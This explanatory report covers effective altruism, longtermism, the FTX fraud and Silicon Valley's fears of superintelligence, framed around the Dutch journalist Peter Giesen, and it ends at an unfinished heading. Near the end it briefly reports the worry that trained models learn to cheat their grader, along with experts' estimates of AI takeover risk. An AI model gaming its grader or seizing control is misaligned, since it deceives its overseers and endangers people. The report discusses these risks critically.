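# Peter Giesen on effective altruism, longtermism and Silicon Valley's ideas about AI

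## Peter Giesen, his essays and the ideas they concern

Peter Giesen (born 1959) is a Dutch historian and journalist who has worked for the national newspaper de Volkskrant since 1991. *Peter Giesen*, a short profile from the publisher Uitgeverij Cossee, lists his interests as history, sociology and philosophy. He was the paper's education editor, head of its opinion pages, science editor and commentator before becoming its chief correspondent in Paris. The profile dates from the start of that posting and doesn't cover his later career. It lists two earlier books under English titles: *Let Me Party* (1991), on the real and supposed problems of teenagers, and *Land of Cowards?* (2007), on the history of fear in the Netherlands.

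As a historian of fear, Giesen is likely to have views on the fear of AI. Much of that fear has intellectual roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The two most important philosophers here are Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill. Bostrom, who was born in Sweden, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced the term "existential risk" and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). MacAskill, also of Oxford, helped to found the main organisations of effective altruism and argued for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

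### The record of Giesen's writing

The search found no article by Giesen on effective altruism, longtermism, Bostrom, MacAskill, the technology elite or the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It did not reach de Volkskrant's own archive, Wikipedia or the library catalogues, so such articles may well exist. For now, the dated list of his relevant pieces is empty and his views on these subjects are unknown. This report attributes each argument below to the person who made it.

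Other people wrote about related subjects in de Volkskrant, and a reader could easily credit Giesen with their work. Maarten Keulemans interviewed Bostrom for the paper in May 2015, under a headline about whether machines could exterminate humanity. *Kunstmatige Intelligentie* (Disch, 2015), a bachelor's thesis in philosophy at Leiden, cites the interview as a sign of public unease. In November 2025 the paper published Tom Grosfeld's *De mens is niet te reduceren tot een stukje code* (2025), about the AI pioneer Joseph Weizenbaum and his warning against treating people as code. Grosfeld had already described effective altruism as charity with a calculator in the weekly Vrij Nederland in January 2023. The bibliography of *De ethiek van spaarzaam goed doen* (Geus, 2023), a master's thesis at Radboud University in Nijmegen, lists that article and a long feature from the newspaper Trouw about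 people who give away a tenth of their income or more, but nothing by Giesen.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acts on them. Suppose a donor usually gives to a charity in her own town. An effective altruist would advise her to first find out which charity anywhere in the world prevents the most deaths or illness per euro.

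The oldest root of the movement is a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to calculate which charities achieve most with each dollar. One of its recommendations, the Malaria Consortium, gives children in Africa preventive medicine during the four worst months of the year, at about seven dollars a child. Most of those children would have survived anyway, so the cost of saving one life is far higher. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10 per cent of their income. It had more than 8,000 members when Geus wrote. 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, followed in 2011 and advises people on careers. When the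 two groups needed an umbrella organisation, seventeen people settled on the name Centre for Effective Altruism. The terms "smart giving" and "efficient charity" were also in use at the time.

MacAskill later wrote a stricter definition for philosophers, in which effective altruism is partly research into how to maximise the good "with a given unit of resources" and partly the practice of acting on the answers. He tentatively takes the good to be well-being, and he counts everyone's well-being equally. He leaves open how many resources anyone ought to give. According to Geus, he did so because the movement's leaders disliked a built-in obligation, most members thought of giving as part of a meaningful life and not as a duty, and people of any moral outlook could take part if there was no obligation.

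Geus points out a problem with the definition. If everyone may decide what "the good" means, even a terrorist who carefully calculates results counts as an effective altruist, but if the definition specifies the good too narrowly, it no longer suits every moral outlook. MacAskill replies that, as the world now stands, the best ways to promote well-being are broadly the best ways to promote the good on other views too. That seems right for work against malaria, but the claim depends on present circumstances and becomes weaker as the projects become more unusual.

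Effective altruists often compare health programmes using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, a unit that economists developed. One QALY is a year of life in full health, so a treatment that gives someone ten extra years at 70 per cent of full health is worth seven. These percentages are unreliable, because patients tend to underrate how bad their condition is and healthy people tend to overrate it. Effective altruists answer that some charities do a hundred times as much good as others, a difference too large for such errors to account for. That answer works for a hundredfold difference, but it doesn't help with two charities whose figures are similar, or with projects whose results nobody has measured, such as most attempts to make future AI safe.

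By the same reasoning, effective altruists generally give the unpopular advice not to pay extra for fair-trade or sustainably made goods. They argue that little of the premium reaches the farmer, that boycotting bad factories may deprive poor workers of relatively well-paid jobs, and that the buyer could donate the money she saves. Geus objects that they either ignore illness and fatal accidents in those factories or tacitly treat them as the lesser evil. In the thesis, Geus also points out an inconsistency: effective altruists hope that giving only to proven charities will push others to measure their results, yet they put little faith in the signal that a boycott sends to clothing chains.

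People can give cost-effectively without joining the effective altruism movement. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), the economist Elizabeth Scharpf points out with some irritation that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. *Het beste wat je met je geld kunt doen* (2026), a Dutch guide to giving, has chapters on topics such as talking to children about donations and leaving money in a will, but discusses effective altruism only in its third appendix. Louis Puel's French explainer, *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (2026), instead presents effective altruism as the most influential and least familiar philosophy of the AI revolution. Readers of the guide and the explainer could argue about effective altruism without at first realising that one was thinking of charity and the other of AI.

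### Utilitarianism and expected value

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, a utilitarian would save the five, as would nearly everyone else. The theory conflicts with common opinion when producing the greatest total requires doing something most people consider wrong. For example, if convicting an innocent man would prevent a riot in which five people would die, then under the simplest form of utilitarianism, convicting him is right.

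In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary describes consequentialism, the wider family to which the theory belongs. Consequentialists hold that acting rightly means producing the best consequences, but they can disagree about what makes consequences good. Utilitarians say it is well-being. Crary singles out the treatment of distance as morally radical. On this view, being able to do good on another continent places the same demand on me as being able to help someone in front of me. Singer's example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, even if it ruins his clothes, and Singer sees no relevant difference between that child and one who is starving far away. He also sees no logical place to stop giving before the point where another gift would hurt the giver as much as it helped the recipient.

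Effective altruism adopts utilitarianism's impartial counting of welfare but doesn't require the rest of the theory. Someone who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria prevention and would refuse on principle to steal in order to give more is an effective altruist but not a utilitarian.

Expected value is a tool for choosing when the results are uncertain. It is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes:

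EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives, more than the certain rescue of four. Zell Kravinsky, an American inspired by Singer's essay, used this sort of reasoning when deciding whether to donate a kidney. He had already given away almost 45 million dollars when he read that a kidney donor has a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying. He thought that keeping his kidney would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's, so he gave it to a stranger. Even if the transplant had only a one-in-ten chance of saving the recipient, the expected gain (0.1 of a life) would still be 400 times the expected loss (0.00025).

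Kravinsky had a mortality figure from medical research, but the method becomes contentious when the probabilities are tiny and based on guesswork, and the stakes are enormous. An essay from global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, describes a choice that divides people. A donor can buy mosquito nets that will save several hundred lives in the coming year, or fund research to keep future AI systems from dominating or exterminating humanity. To use invented numbers, if the nets are certain to save 300 people and the research has a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, that chance is worth 8,000 of the eight billion lives today, already more than the nets would save. If we also assume that ten trillion people will live later, the expected gain exceeds ten million lives.

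The result of this calculation depends on the one-in-a-million chance, which nobody knows how to measure and which might be one in a billion. The research might also speed up the technology it was supposed to make safe, and if the chance of that kind of harm were equally large, the expected gain would be zero.

### Longtermism and existential risk

Longtermists add the ten trillion to the count. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral concerns today. The usual argument for it has three premises: people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, there could be an immense number of them, and what we do today can change how their lives go. A longtermist finance minister might spend money on preventing a man-made plague that may be a century away, even if that made hospital queues longer this winter.

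According to Crary's later essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Ord and MacAskill adopted the word "longtermism" for a view popular among a subset of effective altruists, many of them at Bostrom's institute. In Crary's account, these longtermists believe that humanity stands at a crossroads between self-destruction and a glorious future, and that we should give priority to threats to civilisation's survival. They think the most probable threats are engineered pathogens and AI that does not share liberal values. This summary is hostile, but it is probably a fair account of what the group believed. It goes beyond the definition of longtermism, because a person can think the far future matters enormously and still doubt that our own century is the crossroads, or that anyone alive can predict what will help.

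An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review of MacAskill's book in The New Republic, explains Bostrom's concept as a way of judging events by whether they secure or threaten humanity's continued existence. That explanation covers an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, but it leaves out the permanent loss of potential. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would also qualify, even if billions of people went on living under it. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, though by any ordinary standard it would be the worst event in history. Critics find longtermism cold partly because the concept puts such a pandemic in a lower class.

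### Superintelligence, and who has reason to fear it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Disch explains Bostrom's concept by starting with two simpler ones. Task-specific AI does one thing. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. General AI would match human intelligence across an open-ended range of tasks. A superintelligence would beat the chess champion, outdo the best physicists at physics and outdo the best diplomats at negotiation.

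Bostrom thought in 2014 that this would come sooner or later. As Disch reports the argument, task-specific systems will lead to general ones, and once general AI exists there will be no reason to stop. At some point such a system could efficiently improve itself, and an "intelligence explosion" might follow. The weak step is "no reason to stop". If a superintelligence could kill everyone, that is a reason to stop. Whether governments and companies would act on it is a political question that the argument does not settle.

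People can want to stop the development of superintelligence without being longtermists. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* includes the guess that a child born today is more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. Anyone who believed this and cared about one particular child would have grounds for alarm, whatever they thought about future generations or charity. The estimate may be much too high, but an argument against longtermism would not be a reason to lower it. Conversely, a donor can follow GiveWell's advice, regard talk of superintelligence as fantasy, and still be an effective altruist.

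The longtermist and the worried parent may not fear quite the same thing. The New Statesman (2022) points to a passage in which MacAskill considers the death of every human being and remarks that "the AI agents would continue civilisation", possibly for billions of years. The parent's concern ends with the deaths, but a longtermist must also ask whether the machines' civilisation would be worth anything, which depends on what the machines valued and whether they could experience anything.

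## Effective altruism and the collapse of FTX

Peter Singer's 1972 essay was about famine. In outline, its argument runs:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. By giving to aid organisations, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable importance.
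4. So they ought to give.

Few people dispute the first premise. Singer supports the second with the example of the child in the pond, but that example supports a weaker principle just as well. In the New Statesman's retelling, the principle is that we should stop something very bad from happening if we can do it "at minimal cost". Someone who accepts only that might give two per cent of her salary and feel she had done her duty, while Singer's version would require her to keep giving.

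The third premise is a factual claim and could be false. Unlike the passer-by, who can see whether the child is breathing, a donor has to trust an organisation on another continent, and her money prevents no harm if the organisation wastes it.

### Choosing between charities

Singer's conclusion leaves open which organisation should get the money. Effective altruists add that it should go where it does the most good. How much this matters depends on what it costs to save a life. A hostile essay in The New Atlantis, *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, gives one estimate. It equates the £15 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism spent on a fifteenth-century manor house outside Oxford with 3,458 lives that malaria prevention could have saved, or about £4,340 a life. At seven dollars a child, £4,340 pays to treat about 800 children, so roughly one child in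 800 survives because of the treatment.

Suppose a donor gives £20,000 to a malaria prevention charity, which saves between four and five children with it. If each child gains fifty healthy years, the donation produces about 230 QALYs. If a second charity pays for a treatment in British hospitals that costs £20,000 per extra healthy year (an invented figure), the malaria charity does about 230 times as much good with the same money.

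If a donor who accepts Singer's second premise picks the hospital, at least four children she could have saved will die. To justify that choice, she would have to name something of comparable importance that she would lose by saving them. Her gratitude to the doctors who treated her father is a real reason to give there, but probably not a strong enough one.

However, the calculation is only as reliable as the price it uses. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, Wenar (2024) advises anyone who meets an effective altruist to ask how many people they have killed. The advice is provocative, but it raises a fair question, because a price per life saved means little unless it also accounts for the harm that the aid does.

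### Earning to give

If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the donor's salary matters as well as her choice of charity. Earning to give means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Malik (2023), in *Ineffective Altruism*, quotes MacAskill's case for finance as an ethical career, which is that by earning as much as possible and giving to the best causes, "we can each save hundreds of lives". This is roughly right, since a banker who gives £25,000 a year for 35 years gives £875,000, enough to save about 200 lives at £4,340 each. MacAskill says that he lives on £26,000 a year and gives away the rest.

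His careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, raised eyebrows early on by advising graduates to become philanthropic bankers instead of aid workers, according to the London Review of Books' *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*. The advice rested partly on the argument that if a graduate turns down an aid job, another capable applicant will probably do it nearly as well, whereas whoever takes the banking job in her place will probably not give half the salary to malaria prevention. The argument is clever, but it can excuse a great deal, since a broker who sells bad mortgages can also point out that someone else would have sold them.

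Sam Bankman-Fried became the most famous person to follow this advice. According to Táíwò and Stein's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, MacAskill pitched the idea to him when he was in his third year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bankman-Fried first traded securities, then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and later founded FTX. He also controlled Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. In 2022 he signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their fortunes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023) quotes his short letter, in which he wrote in utilitarian terms of a duty to the "long run aggregate utility of the world".

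### The fraud at FTX

Customers deposited money at FTX in order to trade cryptocurrency, and FTX promised to keep it safe. At the start of November 2022 the company was worth 32 billion dollars. Then customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay, because Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with perhaps a million creditors, by the count in MercatorNet's *Will the 'effective altruism' movement go up in smoke along with FTX?*

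Customers lost about 8 billion dollars, investors 1.7 billion and lenders 1.3 billion, according to the trial judge's figures reported by Neumeister (2026) in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. Neumeister also reports the appeal judges' account that customers' money went to property, political contributions and investments. Bankman-Fried's defence had argued that he acted in good faith while two legitimate businesses failed in a market downturn. The jury rejected this and found him guilty on all seven counts on 2 November 2023. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024. The *Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive* has the transcript of all nineteen trial days.

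On appeal, Bankman-Fried complained that the judge had excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence on 12 June 2026. Its central point, quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), was that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". That same week he applied for a presidential pardon. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The government's answer was due on 16 November, and as of late October the court had no date for deciding whether to hear the case.

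The bankruptcy estate has since paid out more than many people expected. By the summer of 2026 it had set total payments on customers' accepted claims at 105 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). But the estate values each claim at the prices of 11 November 2022, so a customer whose coins have since tripled in price gets enough to buy back about a third of them. Bankman-Fried still maintains his innocence and calls the collapse "a run on the bank".

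### Maximising and fraud

Dorf on Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (2023) comes close to saying that effective altruism caused the fraud at FTX. It describes Bankman-Fried as a sincere effective altruist who committed real crimes for altruistic aims. In this account, the fraud was part of the plan, and "the only bug was getting caught". He saw no contradiction, it argues, because effective altruism grows out of a kind of utilitarianism in which the ends justify the means.

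This is too strong as a description of the movement, whose members need not be utilitarians, but it is more plausible for Bankman-Fried, given his letter. It is hard to know how sincere he was. He was a major donor to the Democrats before the collapse. Beck (2026) notes in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* that in February 2026 an account in his name was blaming the Democrats for "insane regulation" and praising President Trump. The application for a pardon came a few months later. His statements of principle seem to follow his interests, and that may have been true in 2022 as well.

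Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk is better evidence. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of losing it. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so someone who strictly maximises expected value would never stop. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, about 1 in 840.

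Most people avoid such bets with their savings because a second million improves a life less than the first. That reason is weaker for a philanthropist, since the ten-thousandth child he protects from malaria gains as much as the first did. So the philosophy can make a donor more reckless with his own money, but not necessarily with other people's. If Bankman-Fried had bet only his own fortune and lost it, the main victims would have been the charities counting on him. Effective altruism therefore seems to explain the gambling better than the theft. Theft on this scale also happens without effective altruism, as it did at Enron, which John J. Ray III helped to clean up before he took over FTX in bankruptcy.

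After the collapse, MacAskill condemned the fraud and pointed out that he had written in *What We Owe the Future*, only months before, that good ends do not justify violating people's rights. The book gives two reasons. Calculations in favour of doing harm are almost never correct in practice, and doing harm is plausibly wrong even when the result would be best. The first reason wouldn't stop someone who trusts his own calculations more than other people's, but the second would. The second is also close to the appeal court's position that taking the money was fraud whatever Bankman-Fried meant to do with it later. But this limit on maximising needs a justification other than maximising, and MacAskill offered it only as plausible. His reply shows that the movement's best-known philosopher rejected fraud in print before FTX fell, but not whether young people drawn to the movement by its calculations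 also took in the limit.

### Warnings and money

The movement's leaders are also accused of disregarding warnings about Bankman-Fried. Several people had left Alameda in 2018 after a dispute with him, and some of them told leading effective altruists that he was not to be trusted. The leaders nevertheless kept him as their most celebrated donor. MacAskill advised the FTX Future Fund, the foundation through which Bankman-Fried gave to longtermist projects, until MacAskill and the fund's staff resigned in the week of the collapse.

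The New Yorker's article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* concludes that the movement's leaders could not have known that FTX would collapse, but had every incentive to ignore warnings. The first claim seems right, since professional investors with much better access to the company and 1.7 billion dollars to lose did not foresee the collapse either. But this is only a partial defence. Investors were risking money, while the movement was lending Bankman-Fried its good name, and for that decision it was enough to know that former colleagues thought him dishonest. Vox's somewhat angry *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) calls for guardrails but acknowledges that the movement has saved lives. One obvious guardrail would be a limit on how much of an organisation's budget can come from a single donor.

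Some outsiders were wary of effective altruism before the scandal. In the Netherlands, Daemen (2022) published *Wees gewaarschuwd voor al te effectieve altruïsten* ("Be warned about all too effective altruists") in Bij Nader Inzien on 4 October 2022, more than five weeks before the bankruptcy. Dutch interest in the method continued after the scandal. In February 2023, Filosofie Magazine published *Effectief altruïsme* (2023), a piece with Huub Brouwer, whose subtitle describes the method as doing sums for a better world.

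### Systemic change and rich donors

The oldest complaint is that effective altruists treat the effects of poverty but not its causes. Malaria nets are uncontroversial, but the people who pay for them would object to a campaign for higher taxes on wealth or stricter rules on banks. Táíwò and Stein fear that the movement will end up as a "playground for wealthy donors". The list of donors gives some support to this fear, since it includes Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the week FTX fell, The New Republic suggested that a rethinking of effective altruism might be the one good thing to come of it.

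Effective altruists usually reply that they have nothing against systemic change and would fund it if it did the most good. They are also active in politics. Wenar notes their major efforts to influence American politics, and Bankman-Fried spent customers' money on political contributions. To prove that fear of billionaires decides the agenda, a critic would need to show that a donor's objection led an organisation to drop a cause that had done well in the calculations. None of these critics gives such an example. A more innocent explanation is that people who like measurement choose what they can measure, and it is far easier to count deaths from malaria than to work out what a change in tax law achieved.

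But the innocent explanation also causes problems. Suppose a £10 million campaign might win a law that saves 50,000 lives. If its chance of success is 1 per cent, it saves an expected 500 lives at £20,000 each, and malaria prevention is much better value. At 10 per cent, the cost per life falls to £2,000 and the campaign is clearly better value. Nobody knows which figure is right, so a cautious donor may well prefer malaria prevention. But an effective altruist who funds AI safety research based on a guessed probability can't reject the campaign for that reason.

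## Longtermism, Silicon Valley and the fear of AI

Longtermists think the future could contain so many people that they will fund AI safety research on the basis of a guessed probability. MacAskill defends each premise of their argument in *The Case for Longtermism*, a 2022 essay for The New York Times.

To show that future people count, MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hike. If a child later cuts herself on the shards, it makes no moral difference whether that happens next week or a century from now. There could also be a great many future people. Humans have so far lived about four trillion years in total. If humanity lasts another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, with a tenth of today's population, people will live another 800 trillion, so about 99.5 per cent of human life is still to come. MacAskill's biggest doubt was whether we can do anything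 to help these people, but he dropped it once he came to believe that AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses might soon determine whether there is a future at all.

The bottle example shows that we shouldn't harm a child who is going to exist, but longtermists need more than that. If humanity dies out, that child never exists and never cuts herself. To count her absence as a loss, we have to believe that bringing happy people into existence is good in itself. Longtermists who add up total well-being do believe this. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk she gave in Delft, Crary (2026) points out that this leads to what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that a world of happy people is worse than a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Ten billion people with a well-being of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion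 people at 1 each have a total of a trillion, so on this view the second world is better.

The rival view is that only people who already exist, or will exist whatever we do, count. It also has an awkward result, since it gives us no reason to avoid conceiving a child who would live in constant agony. It is reasonable to be unsure which view is right, and anyone who is unsure should give less weight to very large numbers of future people.

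### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom supplied such numbers in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. At about a century per life, that gives:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. If we cut the risk of extinction by that much, the expected gain is:

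10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is 100 million lives. At £4,340 a life, malaria prevention would need £434 billion to save as many.

This was Bostrom's cautious figure, because it leaves out space colonisation. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's fiercest critics, used a larger one in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres offers a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10²³ people who could live if humanity colonised the surrounding galaxies. That percentage comes to ten billion people, so by Torres's reckoning a longtermist has to abandon the poor. The example isn't quite fair, because it compares numbers of people without saying how much each of them gains. But this objection doesn't help the longtermist, since Torres could make the future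 benefit larger.

### Tiny probabilities

With stakes this high, even absurd possibilities can dominate a decision. Suppose a man in the street says his machine will kill 10¹⁶ people unless he gets five pounds. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves 10,000 lives in expectation, a far better return than any charity offers. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Hardly anyone would pay, yet it is difficult to say what is wrong with the calculation. Tyler Cowen's interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, on Conversations with Tyler, raises the good question of where we should get off if moral philosophy is "a train to crazy town".

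We could avoid this conclusion by ignoring every chance below, say, one in a million, but we would then also have to ignore a factory that exposes each of 100 million people to a one-in-two-million risk of death, which would kill about 50 of them.

Longtermists have a better reply in the case of AI, which is that the risk isn't tiny. MacAskill cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes in the next century, and compares it to Russian roulette. One donor can change those odds only slightly, but the same is true of one voter in an election. If Ord's estimate is anywhere near right, this reply works. It also makes Bostrom's calculation unnecessary, because a risk that large is worth reducing even if we don't count 10¹⁶ future lives.

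### Effects that nobody can foresee

Chugg complains in *What we don't owe the future* that people who urge us to care for the distant future offer nothing concrete. MacAskill does list concrete projects, such as testing waste water for new viruses and installing ultraviolet lamps that sterilise indoor air. Those would help people within a few years, so they are sensible with or without longtermism.

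Whether anyone can deliberately steer the distant future is harder to settle. MacAskill thinks people can. His example is the end of slavery in the British Empire, which he credits to abolitionists' moral arguments and not to economics. Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long Run* points out that history might depend on small events and still be too random to steer. The abolitionists were also trying to free people who were alive at the time. Perhaps the lesson of their success is that we should deal with present evils and not try to steer the long run.

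Extinction is a special case because it is permanent, so we can know that a species that dies out now will still be extinct in the year 10,000. But we can't know how long humanity would last if it survived this century, and Bostrom's result depends on that. The philosopher David Thorstad made this point in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose a billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction is one in six in every century, including ours. Humanity would then last about six centuries on average, or six billion lives, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in this century's risk would save 60 lives instead of 100 million.

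So longtermists who believe the risk is high now must also believe it will fall steeply later. MacAskill argues that our era is unusual because economic growth can't continue at today's rate for even 10,000 years. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the twenty-second century will be safe.

Even within ten years, efforts to make AI safe have unexpectedly added three competitors to the AI race, all promising better or safer AI. In Crary's chronology, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. Dario Amodei and others then founded Anthropic in search of a better approach, and Musk started xAI in 2023 "to build a good AGI".

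### Crary on longtermism's origins

Crary thinks the usual history of effective altruism has the order backwards. That history begins with Singer's essay on famine, continues with Ord and MacAskill's charities and treats longtermism as a late offshoot. As a graduate student, Bostrom joined the email list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists. Transhumanists hope that genetic engineering, AI and nanotechnology will free people from ageing and disease and eventually turn them into something more than human. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined "existential risk" in 2002 for threats to that posthuman future. The next year he argued in "Astronomical Waste" that settling space would be so valuable that reducing the risks to it should be our top priority.

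Another member of the list was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later started two blogs on rationalism, a programme for improving human reasoning. He wrote there about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the Oxford movement adopted the name. Ord was active on one of the blogs by 2009.

Crary's history is convincing about Bostrom and longtermism, but less so about effective altruism as a whole. Her evidence that Ord took the idea from AI circles is that he "would have been aware" of it. GiveWell was already comparing charities in 2007.

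Crary's claims about money and admiration are better supported. Musk called "Astronomical Waste" "likely the most important paper ever written" and said that MacAskill's book closely matched his own philosophy. He gave 14 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it 650 million. Crary says that technology leaders get moral cover in return. If AGI makes countless happy digital beings possible, then the exploitation of workers and the enormous energy use of today's systems start to look minor. Kemper (2024), in *Deep Time and Microtime*, similarly argues that Silicon Valley funds longtermism because it makes present injustices seem marginal.

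The philosophy can serve that purpose, and Musk's claim that his businesses "are philanthropy" suggests that he uses it that way. But he has to read Bostrom selectively to do so, because Bostrom's top priority was to reduce risk, which is a reason to build dangerous technology slowly or not at all.

### TESCREAL

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, named this family of ideas in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that self-improving AI will soon transform the world), cosmism (a hope of spreading through space and merging with machines), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics and say that it drives the race to build AGI. They also argue, independently of this history, that engineers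 can test a machine with a defined task, but nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024) that the label joins people who disagree with one another. In a good example from Crary's talk, Yudkowsky wants the United States to halt AI research and to bomb rogue data centres if necessary, while accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible. A theory that puts both under one ideology can't explain this disagreement. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that people can disagree and still share an ideology, and that both sides here expect AI to decide humanity's fate. But many effective altruists, such as a donor who only buys malaria nets, don't share even that expectation.

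A list of beliefs is more useful than a list of movements, because we can check each person against it. Clingendael's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2026), a report from the Dutch institute for international relations, takes this approach to executives such as Musk, Altman and the investor Peter Thiel. The beliefs it describes include that engineering and data can solve political problems, that liberty means freedom from regulation and democratic constraint, and that accelerating technology will bring abundance and even release from biological limits. People who hold all these beliefs have little reason to slow technological development.

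### Who gains from talk of extinction

Critics have said for years that the fear of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as data theft and biased algorithms (Taipei Times, 2023). Critics repeated this in the autumn of 2026, when developers' own warnings became louder. In *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), published by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Nadia Benaissa wrote that developers were raising the alarm because they were now at risk themselves, although AI had long been harming other people every day. Walraven (2026), in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, observes that Amodei and other technology leaders met President Trump in September to discuss superintelligence, and that the meeting produced an agreement of little more than 300 words to prevent the end of the world.

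AI companies can gain from warning about the dangers of AI. Investors may be drawn to a product said to be powerful enough to take over the world, and safety rules may weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. The software expert Bert Hubert heard "no coherent story" in the AI bosses' warnings, according to NPO Radio 1's *Techexpert Bert Hubert over waarschuwing AI-topmannen*. Calling for a slowdown while running one of the leading companies is odd, but a company that stopped alone might lose its place to a less careful one.

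The charge fits former employees of these companies much less well. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of ignoring the risk of extinction. Within days a former Google DeepMind employee gave a similar warning, as Nieuws.nl's *Opnieuw waarschuwt AI-onderzoeker dat AI mensheid kan uitroeien* (2026) reported. If the warnings were only marketing, we would expect people to stop giving them after they left.

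### What the criticism says about the risk itself

An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. A burglar alarm salesman has a motive to exaggerate burglary, but we can check the police figures. No such figures exist for an AI takeover, so we depend heavily on expert judgement. Crary's history matters a little here, because if several experts learned to fear AI from the same blog, their judgements are not independent.

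Some of the witnesses have a different background. Geoffrey Hinton, who became famous for his work on neural networks, put the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Miailhe in *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*. In an earlier round of the Dutch debate, De Groene Amsterdammer quoted Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, who wrote that the systems of the time were nowhere near an existential danger but that he couldn't be sure about those of one, two or five years later.

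Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, is closer to the circles that Crary describes, and more alarmed. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to cheat the grader. Nearly everyone a takeover that soon would harm is already alive.

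### The Dutch letter against Klöpping

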